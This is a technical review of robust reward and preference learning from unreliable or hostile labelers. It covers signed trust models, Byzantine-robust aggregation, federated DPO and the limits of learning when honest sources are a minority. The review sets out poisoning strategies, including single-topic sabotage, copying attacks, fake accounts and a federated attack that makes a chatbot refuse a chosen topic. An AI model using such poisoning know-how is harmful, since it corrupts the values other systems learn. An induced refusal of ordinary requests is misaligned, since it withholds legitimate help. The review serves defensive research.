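Both models have a flaw that more data cannot fix, because reversing every reward and every trust parameter leaves the label probabilities unchanged. In the model with trust parameter α, each label's probability depends on α and the reward gap Δ only through their product, and (−α)(−Δ) = αΔ. In Crowd-BT, replacing r with −r and each q with 1 − q swaps the two terms of the formula and leaves their sum unchanged.

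Any set of labels that fits three honest sources and one reversed source thus fits one honest source and three reversed sources equally well, with the opposite reward. The labels also don't determine the reward's scale, since doubling every reward and halving every α fits them equally well. The unknown scale is harmless, but the wrong sign would make a robot pursue what people tried to steer it away from.

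The learner has to break the tie using something other than how well each reading fits the labels. GLAD uses a normal prior for α with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which makes an α of 1 about 7.4 times as likely as an α of −1. With three sources at one of these values and one at the other, the prior favours the reading with three honest sources by 7.4², or about 55 to 1, so it in effect acts as a majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues also let the user fix the labels of images whose true category is known, and Crowd-BT, according to Shejole and colleagues, needs questions with known answers to set its starting values.

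Crowd-BT's other stabiliser is an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) explain in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*. It keeps scores from becoming extreme when data is sparse, but it doesn't help with the sign, because one win and one loss fit a ranking and its reverse equally well.

The ambiguity also complicates some results from Shejole and colleagues. In their synthetic tests, they drew each worker's competence uniformly from −1 to 1, so about half the workers were reversed and there was no clear honest majority. The models with signed trust still did well, but this probably depended on their starting values or priors.

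### How TriTrust-PBRL learns trust and reward together

The earlier models score a fixed list of items. A robot needs a reward function that also covers behaviour nobody has compared, and it will go on to optimise that function. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, extend signed trust to this case with a method called TriTrust-PBRL, where PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning. Sources compare short clips of the robot's behaviour. A neural network R adds up the reward of every step in a clip, and source k prefers clip A to clip B with probability

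σ(α_k Δ), where Δ = R(A) − R(B).

Training minimises ℓ, the negative log-probability of the recorded label, over all the comparisons. Let y be 1 if the source chose A and 0 if she chose B. The gradient of the loss with respect to her trust is then the sum, over her comparisons, of

[σ(α_k Δ) − y] × Δ.

Suppose answer A's reward is 2 higher than answer B's and the trust in a source is zero, so the model gives her a 50% chance of picking each answer. If she picks A, the gradient is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, and since training moves against the gradient, her trust rises. If she picks B, the gradient is +1 and her trust falls. If she picks at random, these changes cancel on average. If her trust were 1, each choice of A would raise it with strength 0.24 and each choice of B would lower it with strength 1.76, so random choices would pull it back towards zero.

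Plain gradient descent on this loss runs into trouble with scale. All the α's start at 0.01, which would leave the reward with almost no gradient, and later the trust of a consistent source could grow without limit. Hosseini and colleagues therefore replace each α_k with

ᾱ_k = tanh(α_k) / max_j |tanh(α_j)|.

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and the division gives the most strongly trusted or distrusted source a value of exactly 1 or −1. Every ᾱ_k starts at 1, so the first step is ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

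The second change splits the loss in two:

- reward loss = w_k × ℓ(ᾱ_k Δ), which adjusts only the reward
- trust loss = ℓ(ᾱ_k Δ), which adjusts only the trust parameters

The weight w_k is K|tanh α_k| / Σ_j |tanh α_j|, where K is the number of sources. Suppose three sources have tanh values of 0.8 and a fourth, who answers nearly at random, has 0.1. Their normalised trusts are 1, 1, 1 and 0.125, so for the same prediction error, trust alone would give the fourth an eighth of the others' influence on the reward. The weights are 1.28 for the first three and 0.16 for the fourth, which reduces her influence to a sixty-fourth of theirs. A source who answers in reverse, with a tanh value of −0.8, still has a weight of 1.28, and her negative trust flips her labels. If the reward loss could also change the trust parameters, the learner could reduce that loss by lowering the weight of any source whose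 labels were hard to fit.

Finally, the initialization breaks the sign ambiguity. The final layer of the reward network starts at zero, so every clip begins with the same reward. The trust gradient has Δ as a factor, so it is zero at the first step, while each label pushes the reward towards the clip it favours with strength one half. With three honest sources and one reversed source, the net push is in the right direction and half as strong as it would be with four honest sources. Once the reward roughly ranks the clips, the trust parameters begin to separate, and inverting the reversed source's labels strengthens the same ranking.

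### When it finds the right sign

Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method without a robot, on 500 artificial trajectories with a known target reward. Each source labelled 256 pairs from its own block of trajectories. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the target. The table shows the share of correct runs over 200 random seeds, with the learned reward starting either at zero or at large random values.

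| Sources | Reward starts at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 honest, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 honest, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the failures in the last column to the arbitrary direction of a random starting reward, which favors whichever sources happen to agree with it. That alone would suggest a success rate of around half, but the rates with honest majorities were well below that. A likely reason is that a large random reward makes every source look unreliable at first, so the first updates lower all the trust parameters together. These parameters start at 0.01, so a small overshoot makes them negative, and the learner then inverts the honest labels. This would also explain why a random start did better when most sources were reversed. Smaller random starts, about the size a standard network would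 produce, still gave the right sign in at least 92% of runs with more honest sources than reversed ones.

A larger test covered all 66 ways of dividing ten sources into honest, random and reversed. Starting from zero, the method found the right sign in about 99% of runs when honest sources outnumbered reversed ones. It did little better than chance when the numbers were equal, and it learned the opposite reward when reversed sources outnumbered honest ones. Random sources hardly affected this threshold, though a large number of them made it less sharp when honest and reversed sources were nearly equal in number. The method can therefore work without an honest majority, for example with three honest sources, two reversed and five random.

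Every source in these tests supplied the same number of labels. If a learner draws its training batches from a common pool, a source that supplies more labels has more influence on the decisive early steps. One adversary who labels four times as many clips as each of three honest labelers could then outvote all three.

### What trust estimation adds to a robot's learning

The robot tests build on PEBBLE, a method that alternates between training a reward from comparisons and training a policy on that reward. In the main tests, one of the four simulated sources gave reversed preferences. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a learner given the true reward. Ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons one at a time, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success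 rate. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the next-best method scored 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth source answered at random instead of reversing its preferences.

PEBBLE's collapse is a little surprising, because reversing a quarter of the labels only halves each preference's margin over an even split. With enough comparisons, an unweighted fit would still rank the clips correctly. The failure presumably comes from limited feedback and from the feedback loop between reward and policy, where early mistakes determine which clips the sources see next. In principle, plain averaging starts to prefer the wrong clips at about the same point as TriTrust-PBRL, when reversed labels outnumber honest ones. Trust estimation mainly helps by getting more information from the labels while honest ones are still the majority.

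A test with five sources on a walking task supports this reading. A mix of two honest sources, two random ones and one reversed one scored 533 with 500 comparisons. Replacing the reversed source with another random one lowered the score to 263. Reversed sources gave higher scores than random ones in three of the four such pairs, but the advantage had faded by 3,000 comparisons.

Hosseini and colleagues also built a version with the same reward network but Crowd-BT's formula instead of signed trust. It learned more slowly on the walking task and levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for the full method. The test setup favours signed trust, because the simulated sources chose their labels using its formula. Real people who lie at a constant rate would fit Crowd-BT's formula better.

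### Comparisons that no two sources share

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the reward and the trust parameters, up to scale, sign and an added constant. The proof requires a chain of comparisons linking all the trajectories. It also requires a chain linking all the sources, in which each neighbouring pair has labelled at least one comparison in common whose options differ in reward.

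The experiments do not meet the second condition because no two sources label the same pair. Suppose one source compares only motorway clips and another only city clips. If the reward for city driving can vary independently, reversing the signs of both that reward and the second source's trust leaves every probability the same. The sign ambiguity then arises separately for each source instead of once for the whole dataset, and a majority among the other sources cannot resolve it.

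The shared reward function prevents this in the experiments. The artificial trajectories have 16 features and a single set of weights, so the learner can't reverse the reward on one block without worsening the fit on the others. A large neural network has more freedom, and Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover the robot tests. A developer could satisfy the condition by giving labelers some comparisons in common. One shared comparison per pair of labelers would be enough for the theorem, but only because it assumes the learner knows the exact probability of each answer. In practice a single answer reveals little, so the overlap would have to be larger.

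### Adversaries who do not always lie

A saboteur who reverses every label is no threat if the learner can invert her labels and honest sources outnumber saboteurs like her. She would do better to reverse only some of them. Hosseini and colleagues tested a fourth source who reversed her preferences on a random subset of comparisons and answered the rest honestly. The learned reward had the right sign in all 200 runs. The learner's trust in her settled near zero when she lied half the time and ended up slightly positive when she lied a quarter of the time. The learner no longer gained anything from her lies, but they did little damage.

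Choosing which labels to falsify is much more effective. The earlier saboteur reverses her judgement only on a topic that makes up 2% of her work. If honest labelers have a trust of 1 and every pair has the same reward gap, her trust is about 0.92. Her labels on that topic therefore carry almost full weight.

Saboteurs like her would need to supply 50% of the topic's labels to produce a tie without trust estimation, and 52% with a constant trust parameter for each source. Even at 40%, they shrink the learned gap on the topic from 2.2 to about 0.4.

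Inverting a bad source's answers adds a risk that ignoring them would not. Suppose a labeler misreads the instructions, picks the worse answer for a week and earns a trust of −1. If she then realises her mistake, the learner will invert her correct answers until her trust recovers. A saboteur could exploit this by answering wrongly on every topic except the one she cares about, where the learner would invert her correct answers. People whose sincere tastes differ from the majority's could also end up with negative trust, and the learner would count their preferences as evidence for the opposite.

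### Trust that depends on the question

The obvious fix is to let trust in a source vary with the question. In *Modeling Annotator Expertise* (2010), each annotator's reliability depends on the data she is labeling. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) apply this idea to robot learning in *The Expertise Problem* by making the rationality parameter β a function of the two clips being compared, but they specify their simulated teachers' β functions in advance rather than estimating them.

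*Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin et al., 2025) addresses that problem. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the method learns a neural reward together with a coefficient β_i(s) for annotator i in situation s. The coefficient can't be negative because the main setting assumes that no annotator is hostile. The method also uses a trusted subset of the data to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

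This kind of learner could still do well against the single-topic saboteur. On the topic she targets, she supplies 40% of the labels and honest people supply 60%. Her labels conflict with the reward that the majority supports, so her coefficient for that topic should fall to zero, and the learned gap would then return to 2.2. If coefficients could be negative, the learner would also get some information from her lies.

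The drawback is that the majority on each topic now determines whom the learner trusts there. If saboteurs supply 60% of the labels on a topic, the learner ignores the honest labelers on it, however large the honest majority is elsewhere. Allowing negative coefficients would also bring back the sign ambiguity within each topic. The worst case is an annotator like Rando and Tramèr's, whose secret word creates a topic where nobody else's labels can expose her.

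Estimating trust separately for each topic leaves less data for each estimate. A labeler who is right 90% of the time and answers three questions on a topic has about a 3% chance of getting at least two wrong. With 100 such labelers and 50 topics, around 140 of the 5,000 labeler-topic pairs would look hostile by chance. Methods that share information between similar topics reduce this problem, but a saboteur can exploit them by targeting a topic similar to ones she has labeled honestly.

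In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) analyse evaluators who are truthful in harmless situations but biased in critical ones, where they may be the majority. They prove that no learner can overcome this bias without outside information, and that occasional checks against the truth are enough. Their learner uses the checks to learn where each evaluator stops being reliable. The part of their bound on lost reward that depends on checking is proportional to 1/√p, where p is the chance of a check, so it doubles if the rate of checks falls from 4% to 1%.

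### Annotator reliability in language models

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the correctness channel to language models. Their method estimates a reliability q for each annotator and a separate probability w that each label is correct. Let p be the chance, according to the current model, that the recorded winner is really the better answer. Bayes' rule then gives

w = qp / [qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)].

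For an annotator with q = 0.9, w is 0.97 if the model already gives her choice an 80% chance and 0.69 if the model gives it only 20%. If an annotator with q = 0.1 makes the same surprising choice, w is 0.03, so the learner treats the choice as almost certainly reversed.

Training then alternates between two steps. The first computes w for every label. The second trains the language model with a loss that weights the recorded label by w and its opposite by 1 − w, and sets each annotator's q to the average w of their labels. The method works with DPO and other preference losses because the formula needs only p.

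RE-PO also has the sign ambiguity, since replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q doesn't change the probability of any recorded label. As in TriTrust-PBRL, the start of training matters. In DPO, the implied rewards all start at zero, so p is one half and w equals q. If every annotator starts with the same q above one half, the early updates follow the majority.

RE-PO gives a little more protection against the single-topic saboteur because w differs from label to label. Her q would be about 0.98, since she reports the true preference on 98% of her work, apart from ordinary error. If the honest majority's labels have trained the model to give her false choice a 10% chance, w is 0.84. Her deliberately false label still pushes the model strongly, with strength w − p, or 0.74, compared with 0.9 in plain DPO.

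*REALM* (2026) gives some evidence on whether such estimates are accurate. It learns one expertise value between 0 and 1 for each annotator while fine-tuning a language model, again without known answers. In all 15 of its tests with simulated annotators, the estimates ranked the annotators correctly. On four datasets with more than two possible answers, the estimates for the annotator with a true expertise of 0.9 ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

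On a dataset with two possible answers, the same reliable annotator scored 0.28. This is a bad sign for preference learning, where every question has two answers. When there are many options, honest annotators tend to agree on one answer while careless ones spread their answers over the rest. With two options, everyone who errs on a question gives the same wrong answer, which can look like a rival consensus.

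### Expertise in demonstrations

The same approach works for demonstrators. Beliaev and colleagues estimate demonstrators' expertise to improve imitation learning, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends this to inferring rewards. In the maximum-entropy model, the natural way to represent expertise is to give each demonstrator a separate rationality parameter β.

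In the driving example, the honest drivers' 2% shortcut rate corresponds to a penalty of 3.9 at β = 1. A fully reversed driver would take the shortcut 98% of the time, and the learner could fit her with β = −1. Her trips would then support the estimated penalty instead of lowering it. The attacker who must stay close to honest feature counts takes the shortcut 12% of the time, which fits β = 0.51. A learner that used this value for her would treat her as a somewhat careless driver and keep the penalty at 3.9.

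A single β helps much less if she concentrates her bad driving in one place. Suppose two shortcuts are equally dangerous, and she takes one 12% of the time and the other 2%. The best single value is about 0.66, which predicts 7% for each. The learner can explain the remaining difference only by lowering the penalty at the shortcut she favours, so she still achieves part of her aim. Demonstrations also give a hostile source more freedom than comparisons do. In a comparison, the only alternative to choosing A is choosing B, but a driver can ruin a trip in many ways that fit neither the target reward nor its reverse.

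### Choosing whom to ask

Estimates of each source's reliability can also be used to choose which source to ask next. Chen and colleagues' method already chose the annotator along with the pair to be compared. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies this choice when each teacher's rationality is known in advance. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Hidden Utility Bandit, a framework in which teachers differ in rationality, expertise and cost. Its algorithm chooses both when to ask and which teacher to ask, and it outperforms simpler strategies.

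A less rational source can be a better one to ask than a more rational one. The statistical information in one answer about a reward gap Δ is β² p(1 − p), where p = σ(βΔ). If the gap is 3, a labeler with β = 3 picks the better option almost every time, so her answers show which option is better but almost nothing about the size of the gap. A labeler with β = 1 errs about 5% of the time, but each answer carries around 40 times as much information about the gap. The formula gives the same value for β and −β, so a reversed source would also be worth asking, as long as the learner has the sign right.

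Hosseini and colleagues suggest using learned trust to select sources. That could be a mistake against a saboteur who lies about only one topic. Her honest answers on other topics would lead the learner to trust her, so a learner that sends more questions to trusted sources would give her more comparisons on the topic she lies about than random assignment would.

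## Limiting the influence of any one source

Trust estimation fails when an adversarial source earns a good reputation, because the learner then gives its misleading data nearly full weight. A more cautious approach limits every source's influence, so the learner doesn't have to identify the hostile ones. It fits a separate reward to each source's data, then combines the fitted rewards with a rule that stops any small group of sources from moving the result far.

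Most of these rules come from distributed machine learning, where many computers each send a gradient to a server and some may be Byzantine. The rules work on any lists of numbers, including reward weights.

The usual way to combine the lists is to average them. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi et al., 2017) proved that a single hostile source can set any weighted average to any value. If nine honest sources submit weights that sum to 9, a hostile tenth can make the average −5 by submitting −59.

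### Rules that replace the average

If seven honest sources give a feature the weights 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and three hostile sources each submit −100, the mean of all ten weights is −29.3.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. Here it is 0.85, halfway between the fifth and sixth of the ten values. But taking the medians separately can produce a reward that suits nobody. If three people each care about only one feature, and no two care about the same one, the median of every weight is zero. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses a median over labelers, but to reduce what they gain by misreporting.

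A trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest values and averages the rest. With k = 3, it drops the three hostile values and the three highest honest ones, and the other four average 0.85 again. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies experts who give yes-or-no reports on a yes-or-no question, where the hostile experts know the truth and collude. If the hostile share ε is small enough, no rule has a lower worst-case absolute error loss than the trimmed mean. Hostile experts add a loss of order ε/(1 − 2ε), which doesn't depend on the number of experts, so a larger panel doesn't help if the hostile share stays the same.

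The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the submissions. Each source's submission pulls on this point with the same strength regardless of distance, so a submission of −100 has no more influence than one of 0. With a single weight, the geometric median is the ordinary median. For the three people who each give a weight of 1 to a different feature, it gives every feature a weight of one third. No formula computes it directly, so the learner approximates it in repeated passes.

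Krum picks one source's submission and uses it whole. An obvious way to choose would be to take the submission with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that two colluders can beat this. Suppose eight honest sources submit 1, one hostile source submits −100, and her partner submits −10.2, which is the average of all ten values. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the partner wins. Krum therefore ignores distant submissions:

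1. For each submission, find the n − f − 2 others closest to it, where n is the number of sources and f is the number of hostile sources the developer wants to tolerate.
2. Add up the squared distances to these neighbours.
3. Use the submission with the lowest total.

When three sources submit −100, each submission has five neighbours. Only two of a hostile submission's neighbours are also hostile. The other three are about 101 away, so its total squared distance exceeds 30,000. The submissions 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest total, at 0.19.

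| Rule | Result with three of ten sources at −100 | Hostile sources tolerated among ten | Work for n sources and d weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −29.3 | 0 | n × d |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.85 | 4 | n × d |
| Trimmed mean, k = 3 | 0.85 | 3 | One sort per weight |
| Geometric median | 0.85 | 4 | n × d for each pass |
| Krum | 0.9 to 1.1 | 3 | n² × (d + log n) |

The third column gives the number of hostile sources each rule can tolerate without breaking down. With many sources, the geometric median and the ordinary median both have a breakdown point of one half. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of hostile sources and n is the total, so with many sources it tolerates a hostile fraction close to one half. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Krum to tolerate any hostile minority. With 1,000 sources, Krum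 takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation as the coordinate-wise median.

A combined estimate can fall within the range of the honest values and still have the wrong sign. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest computers send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two hostile ones send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so training moves in the wrong direction.

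Krum also has trouble with a saboteur who lies about only one thing, because it scores each submission by its overall distance from the others. Suppose a reward has 200 weights, and each weight in the honest lists varies around its true value with a standard deviation of 0.2. The squared distance between two honest lists is then about 16. A saboteur who knows the honest lists submits their average with one weight changed from 1 to −1. Her squared distance from each honest list is about 8 + 4 = 12, so Krum selects her list and the learner adopts the reversed weight. The coordinate-wise median is computed separately for each weight, so it keeps this one close to 1.

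### When honest people disagree

These rules work best when honest sources nearly agree. If honest people want different things, one natural target is the average of their rewards, and attackers' input can pass for honest disagreement.

Suppose four honest people give a feature a weight of +1 and three give it −1. Their average is 0.14 and their median is +1. Three attackers then submit −1, so six of the ten weights are now −1. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1, and the trimmed mean with k = 3 returns −0.5. Two attackers would have been enough to reverse the median. The plain average does least badly, at −0.2, because attackers who stay within the honest range cannot exploit its sensitivity to extreme values.

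If a share p of honest people hold the majority view, attackers need to make up 1 − 1/(2p) of all sources to produce a tie. That is 50% when honest people are unanimous, 33% when they split three to one, and 17% when they split 60 to 40.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) found the same weakness when they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits on 25 machines, five of them hostile. The honest machines had different digits to learn from, and the hostile machines copied the gradients of one honest machine. Plain averaging reached 93% accuracy, the geometric median 79%, the coordinate-wise median 64% and Krum 37%. When the honest machines had similar data, all four methods stayed above 90%. A filter would not help against this attack, because every hostile submission duplicates an honest one. Hostile labelers could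 do the same by copying the answers of one sincere person with unusual tastes.

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that no rule can avoid this problem entirely. For example, the routes of ten drivers might show that nine would give up 10 seconds to avoid a left turn and one would give up 40. If the tenth driver is hostile, the right answer is 10. If she drives a bus and her routes reflect a real dislike of left turns, the right answer is the average of all ten drivers, which is 13. The data is the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 1.5 seconds in one of them. More trips from each driver would only confirm the tenth driver's 40 seconds, without showing whether she is hostile.

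In the general theorem, the unavoidable excess loss is at least of order

εζ²/μ,

where ζ² bounds the average squared difference between an honest source's gradient and the honest average, and μ is the curvature of the loss. Doubling the differences between honest people quadruples this minimum.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that when f of n sources are hostile, the worst-case squared error of any rule for combining their submissions is at least f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest submissions. With three hostile sources among ten, this factor is 0.75, so the error can reach 0.87 standard deviations of the honest submissions. With four, the error can reach 1.4 standard deviations.

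They also give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Multi-Krum averages several of the submissions with the lowest totals, and practitioners tend to prefer it to Krum. When three of ten sources are hostile, the proven bounds put the worst-case ratio between 3 and 7.8 for Multi-Krum (averaging seven submissions) and between 1.3 and 10.2 for Krum. These ranges overlap, so the bounds do not show which rule is safer.

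Karimireddy and colleagues reduce the damage by randomly grouping sources, averaging each group, and applying a robust rule to the averages, much as median-of-means does within one dataset. Groups of two halve the variance but can double the share of averages that include a hostile source, compared with the share of hostile sources before grouping. Against the copying attack, grouping raised the geometric median's accuracy from 79% to 91%, but Krum's only from 37% to 53%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping is not guaranteed to reduce the differences between honest submissions, since an unlucky draw can leave them unchanged.

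Centred clipping reached 92% without any grouping. It starts from a guess, caps the length of each source's deviation from it at τ, and adds the average of the capped deviations to the guess. Each of n sources can therefore move the result away from the guess by at most τ/n. The developer has to choose τ, and the best value depends on how much honest sources differ.

The lower bound no longer applies if a single model can satisfy every honest source. A flexible reward model might do this when the sources labeled different topics, but not when they gave opposite answers to the same question.

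### Grouping data by person

Some of the spread among honest sources is sampling error. Even if all labelers have the same preferences, estimates based on ten answers from each will vary, and a hostile labeler can go undetected within that variation. The variation shrinks as each labeler supplies more data.

Suppose honest labelers prefer a brief answer to a detailed one 60% of the time, and 5% of labelers are hostile. If the learner pools all the labels, hostile labelers who always choose the detailed answer lower the observed rate from 60% to 57%. If the learner instead groups the labels by person, and each person has answered 100 such questions, most honest labelers will have personal rates between 50% and 70%, so a rate of 0% stands out. Hostile labelers who want to stay in the honest range can go no lower than about 50%, which lowers the overall rate by only half a percentage point.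 With 10,000 answers each, most honest rates lie between 59% and 61%, and the same strategy lowers the overall rate by only about 0.05 percentage points.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, prove a general version of this. Each source supplies k independent samples from a distribution over a fixed set of outcomes. Honest sources' distributions may each differ from the target by up to η, and hostile sources may choose their samples after seeing everyone else's. The target can then be recovered with an error of order

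η + ε/√k.

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many sources. Collecting a hundred times as much data from each person therefore reduces the hostile sources' effect tenfold but does not reduce the error from genuine disagreement.

The theorem is hard to apply directly to reward inference. Its upper bound assumes that fewer than one source in 900 is hostile, and the main algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. The running time is not a problem for a single choice between brief and detailed answers, but a dataset with 100 distinct pairs has 200 outcomes, since each pair has two possible winners.

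Grouping also helps less against the single-topic saboteur. If her topic makes up 2% of her 1,000 labels, only 20 of them can reveal the sabotage, and an average over 20 labels is about seven times as noisy as one over 1,000.

### Capping each person's effect on every score

When the public rates a large collection of items, most people rate only a few, and many items have few ratings. A median does not protect those items, because one hostile person fully controls the score of an item that nobody else has rated. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) instead requires that deleting any one person's ratings change no item's score by more than a chosen amount L. A group of F hostile people can then move a score by at most F × L.

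To achieve this for one item, Allouah and colleagues choose the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θᵢ|,

where θᵢ is person i's rating. The sum alone would give the ordinary median, and the first term pulls the score towards zero. Unless z coincides with someone's rating, the solution is

z = L × (number of ratings above z − number below z).

With L = 0.1, a lone hostile rating of −100 moves an unrated item's score only from 0 to −0.1. With seven honest ratings near 1 and three hostile ratings of −100, the score is 0.4, while the ordinary median is 0.85. The cap therefore makes the score less accurate when there are few ratings. With ten times as many of each rating, the score rises to 0.8.

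People use rating scales differently. Someone who rates everything between 4 and 5 may have the same preferences as someone who uses the whole range from 1 to 5. Fitted rewards have the same problem, because a labeler who chooses more consistently appears to have larger reward weights. Rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 is not enough when people rate different items.

Suppose four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One person rates the first three as −3, −2 and 0, and another rates the last three as 0, 4 and 6. Stretching each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 1/3 and 1 for the first person and 0, 2/3 and 1 for the second. The third item now has a score of 1 from the first person, the same as the better fourth item has from the second. The error shows in the two items that both people rated, which are 2/3 apart on each scale but 1/3 lower on the second person's.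 Adding 1/3 to all of the second person's ratings gives the four items consistent scores of 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3.

The full algorithm, Mehestan, makes such comparisons between every pair of people who have rated suitable items in common. It uses a capped average to combine the corrections, so that hostile people cannot distort everyone else's scale. It then computes each item's score with the formula above.

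Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers preferences that everyone shares if enough people rate each item and every two people have rated suitable items in common. For the four items above with L = 0.1, their formula requires more than 1,280 raters per item, though fewer may be enough in practice. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, Mehestan recovered the true scores when people rated enough items, but a simpler median did better when ratings were very sparse. Mehestan also resisted hostile voters better with L set to 0.1 than with no cap. The guarantee covers only unanimous preferences, and Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with this kind of cap can always recover preferences that only a majority shares.

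Lê-Nguyên Hoang, one of the paper's authors, belongs to the association behind Tournesol, a public platform where volunteers compare videos to help decide which to recommend. Comparing everyone's scales on such a platform could require a lot of computation, because the work can grow with the square of both the number of people and the number of items. Allouah and colleagues cite Tournesol's published design when they suggest recomputing the scales only occasionally, assuming that people's rating habits change slowly.

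### Fake accounts

A limit on each account's influence does not limit a person who can open many accounts. With L = 0.1, ten fake accounts could move a score by up to 1, which is the minimum spread that Mehestan guarantees between the best and worst items. A median is no safer, since 21 fake accounts outvote 20 honest raters. Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

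Fake accounts also undo the benefit of grouping data by person. If one account supplies 10,000 answers, even a small bias is easy to detect. If an attacker spreads the same answers over 1,000 accounts, each account has only 10, too few to distinguish its bias from noise.

Allouah and colleagues extend their method to accounts with unequal voting rights. The limit then applies to the total rights an attacker holds. If verified people have a right of 1 and unverified accounts have 0.01, an attacker needs 1,000 fake accounts to match ten verified people. She could still open 100,000, so the platform would also have to cap the combined rights of all unverified accounts or make accounts expensive to open.

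### Federated preference learning under attack

Labelers send answers rather than gradients, so in a single training step they are weaker than a Byzantine computer. Flipping one DPO label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, whereas a Byzantine computer can send a vector of any length. Over a whole training run, this difference may largely disappear. Bareilles and colleagues cite work by Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) that suggests an equivalence between poisoned data and hostile gradients. For example, if the learner fits a separate reward to each source, a labeler can pick the reward she wants it to fit and answer every question as a person with that reward would. With enough answers, the fit will approach that reward.

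In federated learning, people or organisations, called clients, keep their data and send a server only the changes their data makes to a shared model. *FedRLHF* (2024) applies this to RLHF by having each client build its own human feedback into the reward. *Vision Paper* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) describes a federated version of DPO in which each client trains on its own comparisons and the server averages the clients' updates, weighted by how many comparisons each client has. A single hostile client can control the result of such an average. If the server cannot check the number of comparisons, the client can also claim more than it has.

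Jiang and colleagues argue that robust rules can limit the effect of hostile clients, which they count as an advantage over storing all preference data in one place. But they acknowledge that the rules assume honest clients send similar updates, and that nobody yet knows how to distinguish poisoning from genuine disagreement. This weakens their case considerably, because they recommend federated training for communities whose preferences differ.

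Most measurements of robust aggregation rules under attack come from related tasks. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), ten clients jointly trained a chatbot to follow instructions, and two hostile ones tried to make it refuse requests on a chosen topic. The chatbot refused 95% of these requests under plain averaging and 92% under Multi-Krum, a robust rule. *FedDetox* (2026) instead cleans preference data on each client's device before training. This can help an honest client who has collected toxic data by accident, but a hostile client can presumably skip the cleaning.

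Trusted data made a much larger difference in *FedReason* (2026), although it tested classification, not preferences. Three of ten clients reversed the sign of their updates. Plain averaging did no better than chance, and the median, the trimmed mean and Krum reached 51% to 57% accuracy, compared with about 88% without an attack. Two methods that checked each client's update against a small trusted dataset reached 85% and 86%.

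## Learning when honest sources are a minority

Trusted data raised accuracy in those federated tests even though seven of the ten clients were honest. When at least half the sources are hostile, the learner needs trusted data or some other information from outside the dataset.

### Why one half is the limit

Suppose 100 people compare careful medical answers with careless ones, and 50 of them are hostile. The argument has four steps:

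1. Let the target reward favour careful answers. The 50 honest labelers pick the careful answer 90% of the time. The 50 hostile labelers pick the careless answer 90% of the time, just as sincere people who preferred careless answers would.
2. Now swap the roles. The target reward favours careless answers, the people who pick them are honest, and the people who pick careful answers are the impostors.
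3. The same 100 people answer with the same probabilities in both cases, so every possible dataset is equally likely in both.
4. An algorithm that sees only the dataset must choose the careful reward equally often in both cases. If it is right 80% of the time in one case, it is right at most 20% of the time in the other.

Every algorithm is therefore right at most half the time in at least one of the two cases. More labels from each person would separate the two groups more clearly, but would not show which group is honest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same point about estimating an average. If half the data is fake and differs from the real data only by a large shift, nothing in the data shows which half is real.

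A hostile majority can make the true reward harder to identify by splitting into groups. If only 20 of the 100 labelers are honest, the other 80 can form four groups of 20, each imitating people with a different reward. The data then fits five rewards equally well. If the algorithm must pick one, there is at least one of the five that it would pick no more than a fifth of the time, even if that were the true reward.

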